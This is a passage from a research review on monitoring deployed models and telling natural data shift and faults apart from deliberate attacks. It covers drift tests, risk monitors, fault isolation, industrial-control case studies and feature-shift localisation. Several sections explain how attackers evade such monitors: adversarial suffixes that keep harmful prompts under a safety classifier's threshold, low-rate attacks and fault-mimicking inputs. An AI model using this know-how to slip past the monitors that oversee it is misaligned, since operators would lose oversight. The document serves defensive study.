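Ordinary variety among users can also set off the monitor. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, but this method is safe only if the sample is free of manipulation. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) found a similar problem in software that detects synthetic voices. Both genuine and fake recordings triggered alerts, because the genuine ones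 had also drifted from the reference data.

The monitor did worst on the attacks that matter most. Leong took 22 harmful prompts whose suffixes had brought DeBERTa's score below 0.5 and fed them into the stream. DeBERTa's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. With the suffix intact, these prompts scored about 0.01, just like harmless ones. All 40 runs reused the same 22 prompts, so nobody should read this as a general miss rate, but the mechanism is clear. A KS monitor on scores reacts to harmful prompts that the classifier recognises and tends to miss those that fool it. (A second classifier, which the suffix was not designed to fool, can expose some of them.)

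Attackers can also make detection harder by keeping their share of the traffic low. In a simulation, KS with a window of 100 raised the alarm in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of messages were shifted. CUSUM, the running total from the innovation tests, needed only 4% but took about 930 messages. It is unclear whether CUSUM would keep its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic, since one run of that experiment gave false alarms in nearly every stream and another in 6.6%.

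### Monitors that look for damage

Because many shifts are harmless, some monitors try to detect a loss of accuracy directly. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, combines a general shift test with signals about harmful content and the model's risk of error.

The most reliable method is to label a sample of incoming data and track the model's loss, but labels cost money. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the number needed by letting a second model guess the labels of the remaining data, then correcting for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

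loss = (loss on unlabelled data, using guessed labels) + (loss on labelled data, using true labels) − (loss on labelled data, using guessed labels)

Suppose an AI judge finds mistakes in 10% of a chatbot's unlabelled answers. On the labelled answers, the judge finds mistakes in 8% and people find them in 13%. The judge undercounts by 5 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 10 + 13 − 8 = 15%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided both samples come from the same traffic. A good judge makes it less noisy. The monitor averages these estimates from the start of deployment and computes a lower bound on the average loss that holds at all times with a chosen probability. It raises the alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal loss plus a tolerance.

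The researchers tried this on a language model that answers exam questions, with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled questions at each step. From step 200 they added questions that were too hard for the model. The average loss passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the labelled questions. The model received about 3,500 questions between passing the limit and the alarm, even though the researchers had allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm.

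The average also hides short attacks. If a model's error rate is 5% for 900 steps and 25% during a 100-step attack, its overall error rate rises only to 7%. The average would hide an attack on a small group of users in the same way.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a three-step method that uses disagreement as a substitute for labels.

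1. *Train*: they train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each input instead of a single one.
2. *Calibrate*: on batches of normal data, they draw many sets of predictions from this range and count how often each set disagrees with the model's main prediction. They record the highest disagreement rate for each batch.
3. *Deploy*: they do the same with batches of new data, and raise an alarm if the highest rate exceeds, for example, 90% of the recorded ones.

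D3M is based on the idea that plausible versions of the model will disagree most about inputs on which the training data gave little guidance, and these are often the inputs the model gets wrong. On three standard datasets with harmful shifts, D3M detected 69%, 74% and 99% of the shifts from batches of 50 inputs. The 69% rate, for heart disease data, varied by 33 percentage points between training runs, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness. They also tested D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict which patients will die within 14 days. The model's accuracy barely fell on patients admitted in later years, and D3M gave few alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell clearly and D3M detected the drop.

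This test is better than KS or MMD at showing whether the model needs attention, but it is less promising against manipulation. The plausible versions of the model share every layer but the last, so an adversarial input that distorts the output of the shared layers could well lead every version to the same wrong answer. Because the versions would agree, the test would not raise an alarm.

### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts and sorting the rest

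Leest and colleagues note that two-sample tests detect covariate shift when run on inputs, and concept shift when run on prediction errors. WATCH similarly uses two betting monitors, one for the inputs alone and one for the model's errors. The second needs labels, because the errors are differences between predicted and true outcomes.

Prinster and colleagues explain the design with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to receive more young adults, whom the model knows well and who are easier to predict, nobody needs an alarm, but an ordinary conformal martingale will raise one. WATCH reacts in stages:

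1. The input monitor detects that the patients have changed.
2. WATCH trains a small classifier to distinguish old patients from new ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of patient has become. If patients under 30 have gone from 20% to 40% of the total, each one in the reference data gets a weight of 2, and each older patient gets 0.75.
3. The error monitor ranks new errors against the weighted reference errors. If the model is as accurate for each kind of patient as before, and the weights are right, the p-values become uniform again and the gambler stops winning.

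If the new patients are much older than any in the reference data, no weighting can make up for the missing cases, and the error monitor raises an alarm too. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would cause a concept shift. The patients would look the same, so the error monitor would raise an alarm but the input monitor would not.

In a test on medical spending data, a harmless covariate shift began after 500 observations. The ordinary martingale raised needless alarms, while WATCH adapted and raised none. On photographs made progressively brighter, WATCH did not respond to the mildest change, responded to the middle one without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm at the most severe. To detect concept shifts in three datasets, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the loss directly. An ordinary martingale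 was just as fast, so WATCH's advantages are that it avoids needless alarms and diagnoses the shift.

A later version of the paper corrects its main theorem by adding a missing condition. Once the values of past observations are known, their order must not affect the next observation. The correction does not affect the experiments, because this condition holds for the covariate shifts that WATCH adapts to.

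Prinster and colleagues call the diagnosis "root-cause analysis". It does help to decide whether a model needs new training data or has learned a relationship that no longer holds, but the "cause" here is a statistical kind of shift. A bank's fraud model could produce every one of these results with or without an attacker:

| Which monitor raises an alarm | WATCH's diagnosis | Possible natural cause | Possible deliberate cause |
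|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Mild covariate shift | More customers shop online before Christmas | Thieves test stolen cards with small online payments, which the model already scores correctly |
| Inputs and errors | Covariate shift too severe to adapt to | The bank takes over the customers of a foreign bank | Thieves choose kinds of payment that are rare in the reference data and that the model scores badly |
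| Errors only | Concept shift | A shop changes the name on its bills, and customers dispute payments they don't recognise | Thieves copy the cardholders' shopping habits, so that stolen cards produce ordinary-looking payments |

KS and MMD sort shifts by size, and the risk and disagreement monitors sort them by harm, but an attack can fall into any of these classes, just as a natural shift can. Thieves have some control over which one, because they choose which payments to make.

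## Fault isolation: reading the cause from the pattern of residuals

WATCH's two monitors can produce three patterns of alarm, and each pattern fits both natural and deliberate causes. Engineers who diagnose machine faults also read patterns of alarms, but they design the alarms to distinguish between the causes they expect. Fault isolation means working out which component or cause is responsible for a detected anomaly. The usual method is to calculate several residuals from the same readings, chosen so that each candidate cause disturbs a different combination of them.

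### Signature tables

Suppose three programs each record the average length of the chatbot's messages: the web server (A), the logging program (B) and the billing program (C). The operators calculate the difference between each pair of averages, which gives three residuals that stay near zero while the programs agree. If one program starts to record the wrong length, the two residuals that involve it move and the third stays near zero. In the table, 1 means the residual moves.

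| Residual | Server miscounts | Log miscounts | Billing miscounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ = A − B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₂ = B − C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r₃ = A − C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is the signature of one fault. If users actually write longer messages, all three counts rise together and no residual moves. So the table separates a faulty count from a real change, which the Kalman filter could not do with a single series of readings. It also gives some protection against noise, because any two columns differ in two places. If the server miscounts but noise hides the movement of r₃, the pattern is 1, 0, 0, which matches no column. The operators then know they have missed something and don't blame the wrong program.

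When two causes share a signature, the residuals cannot separate them. With r₁ alone, an error in the server would look like an error in the log, and adding the billing program solves that problem. But a bug in the logging program still looks the same as someone editing its figures, as it did with the Kalman filter, because both change only B. The operators now know where to look, but they need other evidence to find out who or what changed the figures.

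The table is also valid only if no more than one program fails at a time. If the server's and the log's word counts are both five too high, r₁ is 0 while r₂ and r₃ are both +5. A billing count that is five too low gives the same three values. An attacker who controls two of the programs can therefore make the third look faulty.

### A test for fault against attack

A table of ones and zeros doesn't show how far each residual moves. If the operators record the sizes, the residuals form a vector, and causes that disturb the same residuals may still produce vectors that point in different directions. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, use direction to decide whether a disturbance to a machine is a physical fault or an attack on its controls.

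They describe the machine by the equation

ẋ = Ax + Bu + η

Here x is the machine's state, such as a temperature and a pressure, and ẋ is how fast it changes. The matrix A describes how the machine behaves by itself, u is the command from the controller, and B describes how commands act on the state. The last term, η, is the unknown input, which is any influence on the state that the model does not explain. An attacker who tampers with the commands adds some signal α to u, so the unknown input is η = Bα. A fault of size f produces η = Ef, and engineers know the matrix E from studying how the machine's parts fail. So η lies in the range of B (the set of all vectors that B can produce) for every attack, and in the range of E for every fault.

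The test has two steps.

1. *Estimate the unknown input.* A copy of the model runs beside the machine and receives the same commands. Whenever the copy's state differs from the measured one, a correction of fixed strength pushes it back. Once the copy follows the machine closely, the average correction equals the push that the model lacks, so smoothing the corrections gives an estimate of η.
2. *Compare two distances.* The metric is M(η) = (distance from η to the range of B) − (distance from η to the range of E). A negative value means that η is closer to the possible attacks, and a positive value that it is closer to the possible faults. At zero the test cannot decide.

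In Roy and Dey's example, B = (3, 2) and E = (2, 5), so each range is a straight line through the origin. The distance from a point (p, q) to the line through (3, 2) is |3q − 2p|/√13, and to the line through (2, 5) it is |2q − 5p|/√29. For an unknown input of (2, 5), the first distance is 11/√13 = 3.05 and the second is 0, so M = +3.05 and the input is classified as a fault. For (3, 2), the distances are 0 and 11/√29 = 2.04, so M = −2.04 and the input is classified as an attack.

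Roy and Dey simulated one fault and one attack on this system. The metric had the right sign both times once the estimate had settled, but it was not yet positive during the first 0.2 seconds of the fault. They have not tried the method on a real machine.

The test assumes that a fault and an attack never happen together and that the list of causes is complete, and it can give the wrong answer if either assumption is false. If both of the inputs above occur at once, their sum is (5, 7) and the metric is 3.05 − 2.04 = +1.01, so the test reports a fault although an attack is in progress. An unforeseen disturbance of (1, −1) lies 1.39 from the attack line and 1.30 from the fault line. Both distances are nearly the full length of the vector, so neither cause explains it, but the metric is +0.09 and the test still reports a fault. An operator could avoid this second mistake by also requiring the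 smaller distance to be close to zero.

If the attacker also has a second channel that acts only on the pressure, B gains a column (0, 1). Combinations of (3, 2) and (0, 1) reach every point of the plane, so the attacker can imitate the fault (2, 5) by sending 0.67 through the first channel and 3.67 through the second. The distance to the range of B is now always zero, so the metric can never be positive. Every real fault gives exactly zero, and anything else gives a negative value, which the test classifies as an attack.

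Roy and Dey call such imitations fault-mimicking attacks and give the formula α = B†Ef for them, where B† is the generalised inverse of B. The formula gives the closest imitation possible through the attacker's channels. The imitation is exact only if the fault's effect, Ef, lies in the range of B. With the single original channel and f = 1, the formula gives α = 1.23 and an unknown input of (3.69, 2.46). The metric for that input is −2.51, so the test would still identify the attack.

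An attacker doesn't need to control everything to imitate some faults. In a machine with three measured quantities, two attack channels and two kinds of fault, the range of the attacks and the range of the faults would each normally be a plane through the origin. Two such planes always share at least a line, and on that line an attack has the same effect as a combination of faults. An exact imitation can do no more damage than the fault would have done, because it affects the machine in the same way, but some faults can wreck the machine.

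Roy and Dey also assume that the sensors measure the whole state and that nobody has tampered with them. Even when every assumption holds, the test identifies only how the disturbance entered the system. A bug that makes the controller send a wrong command acts through B, just as an attacker's command does. The test would classify the bug as an attack unless the engineers had listed it among the faults, in which case the fault and attack ranges would overlap.

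Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, allow faults and attacks to happen together, and allow attacks on sensor readings as well as commands. They design four residuals, one each for tampering with commands, tampering with sensor readings, a broken actuator (a part such as a valve or motor that carries out commands) and a broken sensor. Each residual responds only to its own cause, so several causes can be told apart even when they occur at once. In a simulation with an attack on commands and readings followed by an actuator fault and a sensor fault, the researchers identified all of them from the residuals.

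This separation depends on where the attacker can act. Taheri and colleagues assume that attackers can change only what passes over the communication network, and they compare estimates made at its two ends. The attackers may know the whole design but must not control every channel between the two ends. In another simulation, where the researchers deliberately broke one of their design conditions, an attacker could hide the attack completely from the residual meant to reveal it. A faulty router that corrupted the commands would also create a difference between the two ends, so it would presumably look like an attack in these residuals.

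### CyPhERS: signatures from physical and network data

Both of these methods need exact equations for the machine. In *CyPhERS*, Müller, Bao and colleagues (2023) instead learn forecasts from normal data and write the signatures as rules. They tested the system on recordings from a laboratory water network in which pumps and valves move water between eight tanks. CyPhERS forecasts the level of each tank and features of the network traffic, such as the number of packets each device receives. It flags a quantity when its forecast error, averaged over ten seconds, is at least 1.5 times the largest such average in normal operation. The flag also records whether the value was too high or too low, and whether the data had frozen or gone missing.

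The main rules fit in a table. "Sign of an intruder" means contact with an unknown device or an unusual kind of connection request.

| Tank levels | Network traffic | Sign of an intruder | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Normal | No | Physical failure |
| Normal | Unusual | Yes | Cyberattack |
| Normal | Unusual | No | Network failure |
| Unusual | Unusual | Yes | Cyberattack with physical effects |
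| Unusual | Unusual | No | Network failure with physical effects |

More detailed rules narrow down the cause. During a leak between two tanks, CyPhERS flagged one tank as too low and the other as too high while the network stayed normal. In one attack, an intruder placed a computer between two controllers and altered the water levels they reported to each other. CyPhERS first flagged contact with an unknown device at both controllers, then one overfilled tank and one underfilled tank. In all attacks of this type, the network flags came before the physical ones, which could give operators time to prevent damage.

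The recordings contain twenty attacks and nine faults. Müller and colleagues report that the flags identified every type of attack and fault, but they give no accuracy figure because some labels are wrong and some anomalies have no label. For example, one label lists a victim that does not communicate with the controller supposedly attacked alongside it. The researchers compared the flags with the signatures by eye, and a person who knows what happened may find a match more easily than an operator during an incident.

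Nothing suggests that the attackers tried to evade these rules. They worked from an extra computer connected to the network for the attack, so contact with an unknown device gave them away. An intruder who took over a familiar device and sent ordinary-looking messages would show neither sign. If a tank then overflowed, the rules would attribute the overflow to a failed pump or valve. The table treats the absence of an intruder's traces as evidence of a fault, which is safe only if intruders usually leave such traces.

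### Classifiers that learn the signatures

A third approach is to train a classifier on examples of faults and attacks so that it can tell them apart. Borges Hink, Beaver and colleagues (2014) explored this approach in *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination* to help grid operators, whose judgement is less certain when an attacker is trying to deceive them. Many later studies use the same data. Researchers at Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory produced it on a test system with two generators and four relays, which disconnect faulty power lines.

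*Real-Time Power System Event Detection* (2022) lists the 37 scenarios in these data. One is normal operation, two are maintenance, six are short circuits and 28 are attacks. In six of the attacks, the attacker orders a relay to disconnect a line. In sixteen, they change a relay's settings so that it doesn't respond to real faults, and in the other six they alter measurements to imitate a short circuit.

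*Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba, 2026) separates attacks from natural events with a high macro-F1 of 0.92, using only about 27 of 112 electrical measurements. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Five earlier studies checked in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) report accuracy or macro-F1 between 0.89 and 0.94.

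Islam and Shihavuddin found that scores like these depend heavily on how researchers divide the data. The dataset consists of fifteen files, and neighbouring rows in a file are nearly identical. When the researchers split the rows at random between training and testing, 46% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training data, and the best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.905. When they kept whole files out of the training data, its score fell to 0.594, compared with about 0.50 for guessing at random in proportion to the size of each class. In that test, the classifier labelled most natural events as attacks, so an operator relying on it would send the security team to investigate short circuits.

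Identifying the kind of event is harder still. *Stop Early, Stay Simple* (Rashid, Hira and colleagues, 2026) sorted the same data into five classes: normal operation, faults and maintenance together, and the three kinds of attack. No model scored above 0.45 on whole files kept out of training, even though those files contained the same scenarios as the training files. Proportional guessing would score 0.20. The difficulty may be partly because the altered measurements were designed to imitate real faults, but the researchers have not worked out how much this contributes.

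The result was much better on recordings from a digital substation at TU Delft, where the best method scored 0.93 on runs kept out of training. Network traffic alone gave a score of 0.87. Most attack classes in that dataset scan the network or inject messages into it, so they leave traces that a physical fault does not. I expect the difference between 0.45 and 0.93 reflects the choice of attacks and measurements at least as much as the quality of the classifiers.

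In some datasets, a classifier can recognize attacks by how they were staged. Tommy Morris's group, which helped to make the grid data, warns on its page *ics data sets* that its early gas-pipeline and water-tank recordings have this flaw. For example, the researchers ran some attacks at one gas pressure and normal operation at another, so a classifier could score well by learning the pressure. Small tests are another weakness. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) describes classifiers for 18 classes of event, trained on 22 seconds of simulated data and tested on a six-second sequence with six anomalies. Even identifying all six correctly would be compatible with a true success rate of only about 61%, at the 95% confidence level.

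The attacks in the Mississippi and Oak Ridge data followed fixed scenarios, so they could not adapt to classifiers trained later. Islam and Shihavuddin added attackers who do adapt, and let them change each of eight combined measurements by at most half a standard deviation. An attack tailored to one of their classifiers lowered its macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.01, so nearly every event got the wrong label. An attack built for a different classifier left the score at 0.52, which could have been mistaken for robustness. These attackers had an unrealistic advantage because their changes did not have to obey the physics of a power grid. They also altered natural events, so the score reflects false alarms as well as missed attacks.

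### Candidate causes for an AI monitor

Operators monitoring an AI model could use any of these methods if they can list the candidate causes and know the signature of each. They often can for faults in their own software. For example, they know how a program that truncates messages would change the data, and they can check by running it on old messages.

They cannot do the same for "attack", because it covers several causes with different signatures, and a single column for all of them would need contradictory entries. Leong's paraphrased prompts raised the safety classifier's scores, for example, while successful adversarial suffixes kept them low. Someone who poisons the training data may not change the incoming messages at all.

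Operators can give each known attack its own column, but then they depend on having listed the right ones. Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026), in *AquaSense-ICS*, tested detectors on attacks missing from the list. They added simulated attacks and sensor faults to water-quality data, and trained detectors with one type of attack left out. On the missing type, the best detectors ranked data under attack above other data 64% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. The figure ranged from 35% to 93% depending on the type, so training on other attacks helped a great deal against some types but left the detectors worse than chance on at least one.

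Roy and Dey's geometry suggests which causes an AI monitor might be able to separate. Attackers can change the messages in any way that new users can, just as Roy and Dey's attacker could reproduce the effect of every fault once it had a second channel. But an attacker normally can't cut short everyone else's messages, as a software fault can. Isolation is therefore more promising for separating software faults from changes in traffic than for separating attackers from unusual but honest users.

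A monitor also needs to be able to report that no known cause fits. The classifiers that Rashid and colleagues tested assign every event to a known class, much as Roy and Dey's metric classified the disturbance (1, −1) as a fault. CyPhERS handles this better because its general rules can still locate an unfamiliar event and suggest whether it is physical or digital. Allowing a monitor to report an unknown cause gives operators more alarms to investigate by hand, and some of those will turn out to have familiar causes with unusually noisy signatures.

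## Tracing a shift to a feature or a stage of the data pipeline

Signature tables and trained classifiers can identify only causes listed in advance. Operators without such a list can still try to trace a shift to one feature, such as a sensor or a column in a table, or to one stage of the data pipeline, the chain of programs that turns raw records into the model's inputs. The location helps them repair the damage, but it is weaker evidence of whether the shift was deliberate.

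### Testing each feature given the others

The simplest way to find the shifted feature is to run a two-sample test, such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov, on each feature separately. An attacker can defeat this by replaying old data. Suppose two vibration sensors, A and B, sit on the same motor. Their readings, rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.9. An intruder replaces A's readings with a recording from last week. The recording has the same distribution as genuine readings, so a test on A alone detects no shift. But A's readings no longer rise and fall with B's. When B reads 1, A now averages 0 with a variance of 1, instead of 0.9 with a variance of 0.19.

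Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Feature Shift Detection*, therefore test whether the distribution of each feature given all the others has changed. If feature j has not shifted, then

q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) for every value of x₋ⱼ

where p is the distribution of the reference data, q is that of the new data, and x₋ⱼ stands for all the features except j.

This test detects the replay, but it also flags B, because the distribution of B given A has changed as much as that of A given B. Identifying the false sensor requires a third one. Even then, the conditional distributions of the two uncompromised sensors would change somewhat, since each used to depend partly on A. The method therefore attributes the shift to the feature that changed most, not to every feature that fails the test.

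To measure the change, Kulinski and colleagues fit a model to each set of data and compare the models' scores. A score is the slope of the log-probability when one reading changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For each feature, the statistic is

γⱼ = average of (∂ log p(x)/∂xⱼ − ∂ log q(x)/∂xⱼ)²

The slopes come from the joint distribution of all features, which is much easier to model than a separate conditional distribution for each. Since log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = log p(x) − log p(x₋ⱼ) and the last term does not depend on xⱼ, the conditional and joint distributions have the same slope in xⱼ. One calculation therefore gives the slopes for every feature. If the vibration readings follow a joint normal distribution, A's slope is −(A − 0.9B)/0.19 before the replay and −A afterwards. At A = 0 and B = 1, the slope falls from 4.7 to 0. With a third sensor that has a correlation of 0.9 with both,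 γ is 3.8 times as large for A as for either uncompromised sensor.

The method assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sensors and cannot observe the rest. The attacker's best disguise is then to send data that look normal on their own but have no relation to the other sensors' readings. An attacker who controlled every sensor could replay a complete recording, preserving all the correlations between sensors. Kulinski and colleagues warn that compromising several correlated sensors together may be enough to defeat the test.

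This assumption often fails for an AI model. A chatbot user, for example, writes the whole message and so controls its length, wording and topic together. The assumption is more plausible for features from separate sources, such as the text of a message, the age of the account and the payment record.

### Results on simulated and real data

Kulinski and colleagues simulated networks of 25 sensors and shuffled one sensor's readings, which breaks their link to the others as a replay does. They varied the mutual information between that sensor and the rest, which measures how much the others reveal about it. At 0.2, where the others explain roughly a third of its variance, the score-based test found the right sensor in 96% of attacks, and 93% of its detections were correct. At 0.01, where they explain about 2%, it found the right sensor in only 13%. Testing each sensor alone found practically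 no attacked sensors at any level of mutual information. With three sensors attacked at once and the method set to look for three, it found between 50% and 81% of them at a mutual information of 0.2, depending on how the sensors were connected.

Attacks were much harder to detect in real data, because real data also shift naturally. Kulinski and colleagues tested the method on household energy use, gas sensor readings, and COVID-19 deaths in ten US states. When they shuffled the rows, which removes natural change over time, the method detected 89% to 100% of attacks. With the rows in their original order, it raised an alarm in every trial, whether or not there was an attack. When they raised the alarm threshold to allow for the change seen in clean stretches of data, detection fell to 9% for energy, 2% for gas and zero for COVID-19. A more flexible model detected 63% of the attacks on the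 energy data, but nearly half of its alarms were false and it identified the right sensor in only 4% of attacks. The researchers conclude that telling benign shifts from adversarial ones without further assumptions is difficult, and in some cases impossible.

Newer methods work better, but they still need such assumptions. In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 1,350 datasets with simulated shifts. The network can compare two unfamiliar datasets without further training and, unlike the tests of Kulinski and colleagues, does not require the number of shifted features as an input. In their benchmark, methods that test one feature at a time failed entirely on changes that affected only correlations. The network and the conditional tests found these changes, although the network missed some very small ones.

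Barrabés and colleagues assume that, without corruption, the new data would match the reference data. They point out that if every feature shifts, it is impossible to determine whether the difference arose naturally. The schools that joined the chatbot could easily cause such a shift, because pupils' messages might differ from other users' in length, topic, vocabulary and timing.

### When one false reading disturbs the rest

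Kulinski and colleagues also assume that the sensors do not influence each other, which is often untrue in an industrial plant. If an intruder makes a full tank appear empty, the controller may open a valve, which changes the genuine readings of flow and pressure too. The most unusual reading may then be a side effect of the attack, from a sensor far from the one the intruder tampered with.

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested how well attribution methods cope with this. These methods estimate how much each input contributed to an alarm. The tests used 156 manipulations, some from real attacks on two water systems and some from a simulated chemical plant. An earlier study had located eight of ten attacks by picking the components with the largest prediction errors, but this ranking performed poorly on the wider set. More elaborate methods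 did better only if they analysed data from the start of the manipulation. Detectors often raised the alarm either immediately or long afterwards, and attributions calculated at those moments were inaccurate. Combining several attribution methods worked better than any single one.

In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) improved the results for one of the water systems, which has 51 sensors and actuators. Their method replaces one component's readings with readings from normal periods when the rest of the system was in a similar state. The more this lowers the anomaly score, the more of the anomaly the method attributes to that component. The three components ranked highest included, on average, 54% of those the attackers had manipulated. KernelSHAP, a widely used method that ignores the state of the other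 components when replacing readings, reached 5.5%, which is no better than picking three components at random. Even with the new method, operators who checked only the top three would miss nearly half of the manipulated components on average.

### Following a shift upstream

Engineers can use their knowledge of how the parts of a system affect each other to trace a shift to its source. Leest and colleagues propose recording this knowledge in a causal system map, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave and sends them promotions. Customers' behaviour affects the records of their activity, which affect the predictions, which affect the choice of whom to contact. The map also includes conditions that affect how programs process the data, such as the version of a model or whether a table is up to date.

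The conditional tests of Kulinski and colleagues compare each feature with all the others, including those it influences. With a map of causes, engineers can compare each quantity only with its direct causes. Suppose younger customers play 30 songs a day and older ones 10, and the share of younger customers falls from 50% to 30%. The average should fall from 20 songs to 16. If it does, and each age group plays as much as before, the change in customers' ages explains the shift. If the average falls to 13, something else must explain the remaining three songs. Real systems have many causes, and Leest and colleagues suggest dividing the shift among them with Shapley values. Engineers compute these by swapping old and new versions of each part of the system in different combinations and averaging the effect of each swap.

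When an alarm goes off, engineers would work through three questions:

1. *Which subsystem is responsible?* If the choice of customers to contact has changed but the predictions behind it have not, the shift began in the program that makes the choice. If the predictions changed first, it inherited the shift.
2. *Which component within that subsystem changed?* A surge in parsing errors, for example, could explain why recorded activity fell.
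3. *Could a change outside the system explain the shift?* If the shift was already present in the first data to enter the pipeline, engineers check known outside causes, such as a service outage. If none of them explains it, the verdict is "cannot determine".

This last verdict covers hidden faults and unknown outside influences. It would usually cover a coordinated attack by users too, because the map doesn't include the cause of the change in behaviour. But if fraudsters strike during a service outage, engineers may attribute the whole change to the outage. They can guard against this by checking whether the outage explains the full size of the shift, as with the three missing songs.

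Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the maps in experiments. The maps also require companies to track data from collection to final decision, and the researchers describe tracking individual records this way as an open problem.

### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

In their work on counterfactual model testing, Leest and colleagues go a step further and reproduce the suspected causes on old data with known labels. They treat changes in the population and faults in the pipeline separately, because confusing the two led to such large errors in their music-streaming example. Suppose a failed join, the step that combines two tables, has left customers' ages missing in 60% of new records. The method would work as follows:

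1. *Observe the fault.* The pipeline's own records show how often the join failed.
2. *Reproduce the fault.* The researchers delete the age from a random 60% of the old records and fill the gaps with the same default value that the live system uses.
3. *Reproduce the population change.* They give more weight to old records that resemble the new ones in features the fault did not affect, such as country.
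4. *Score the model.* They run it on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known labels.

They tested this on twelve public datasets from the TableShift benchmark and on data about streaming subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. The populations in these data already differed between groups or periods. They then added six kinds of simulated fault: missing fields, failed joins, outdated snapshots, delayed events, changed conversion rules and partly completed software updates. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in their F1 score estimates under faults that caused missing data.

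| What the test reproduces | TableShift | Streaming subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Population change only | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Fault only | 4.0 | 10.2 |
| Both | 2.6 | 6.8 |

Separating the causes and reproducing both generally gave the best estimates, but for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change was slightly more accurate. Running the model again with one fault removed can also show which repair is worth making. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, a failed join affected many customers in week 6, but a changed payment code did more damage, and repairing the join would hardly have helped.

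These experiments assumed that the engineers had identified the faults correctly. The errors grew when several faults occurred at once and only some were identified. The researchers did not test what happens if engineers identify the wrong fault.

The weighting in step 3 also assumes that customers who look alike in the unaffected features still behave alike. In week 8 of the simulated deployment, the share of customers leaving nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show this drop in performance. The researchers could not establish why. An attacker who imitates good customers would break this assumption, so a large gap between the estimated performance and the performance measured from later labels is a reason to investigate. An innocent change in behaviour can also produce such a gap.

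Population changes and pipeline faults can each be natural or deliberate. Someone can deliberately change the population by opening a thousand fake accounts, and an employee can do the same to the pipeline by editing a conversion table.

### From location to cause

One of the faults that Leest and colleagues simulated resembles the replayed vibration readings but happens by accident. When a pipeline fails to refresh a table, the model keeps receiving an old snapshot. Each column still has a plausible distribution, but the columns no longer match current data from other sources. A conditional test would flag the same features whether the refresh had failed or an intruder had restored the old table. An investigator could not distinguish the two causes from the table's data, but might be able to from logs of the refresh and of who had access to the table.

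Locating a shift helps a great deal with repairs. During its outage, Cloudflare spent the first hour and a half on problems with a storage service that was failing only because it relied on the broken software. Most traffic recovered once engineers traced the trouble to the bot-detection model's feature file and installed an older copy. Finding the file did not rule out sabotage, since a saboteur could have corrupted it too. The cause was an innocent error in the query that builds the file. The query did not specify which database to read, so it picked up a second one when the permissions changed. Cloudflare has since begun work on checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, which should protect it against both bugs and sabotage.

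Locating a shift also leaves fewer sources to investigate. Suppose a company buys training examples from twenty suppliers, and the labels shift in the data from only one. The company can question that supplier instead of all twenty. But a software bug or a dishonest employee at that supplier would affect only its own data, so the location does not make either explanation more probable. Similarly, if an account's requests suddenly change, the account may have been stolen, or its owner may have started a new job.

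The location of a shift is evidence of intent only if attacks and faults tend to occur in different places. If data from all twenty of a company's suppliers shifts at the same minute, that suggests a cause in the company's own software, which a dishonest supplier normally couldn't change. A shift confined to the one field that decides whether an applicant gets a loan is more suspicious than a shift in a field that nobody gains from changing. Location is weaker evidence if the attacker can choose where to tamper. Someone who knows that a particular conversion table breaks every few months can tamper with that table, and the engineers may well restore it without asking who changed it.

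## Statistical traces of adversarial inputs

Where a shift occurs is weak evidence of intent, so operators can also examine the inputs themselves. An attacker targeting a particular model often has to search for pixels or characters that change its answer, and that search may leave a statistical trace that ordinary change does not. The clearest evidence of such traces comes from image classifiers.

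### Testing a batch of images

A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a normal photograph and alters it in small steps. At each step, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value in the image would increase the classifier's error, then changes the value slightly in that direction. If a value ends up further from the original than a fixed limit, the attacker moves it back to the limit. A limit of 4/255 means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by more than 4.

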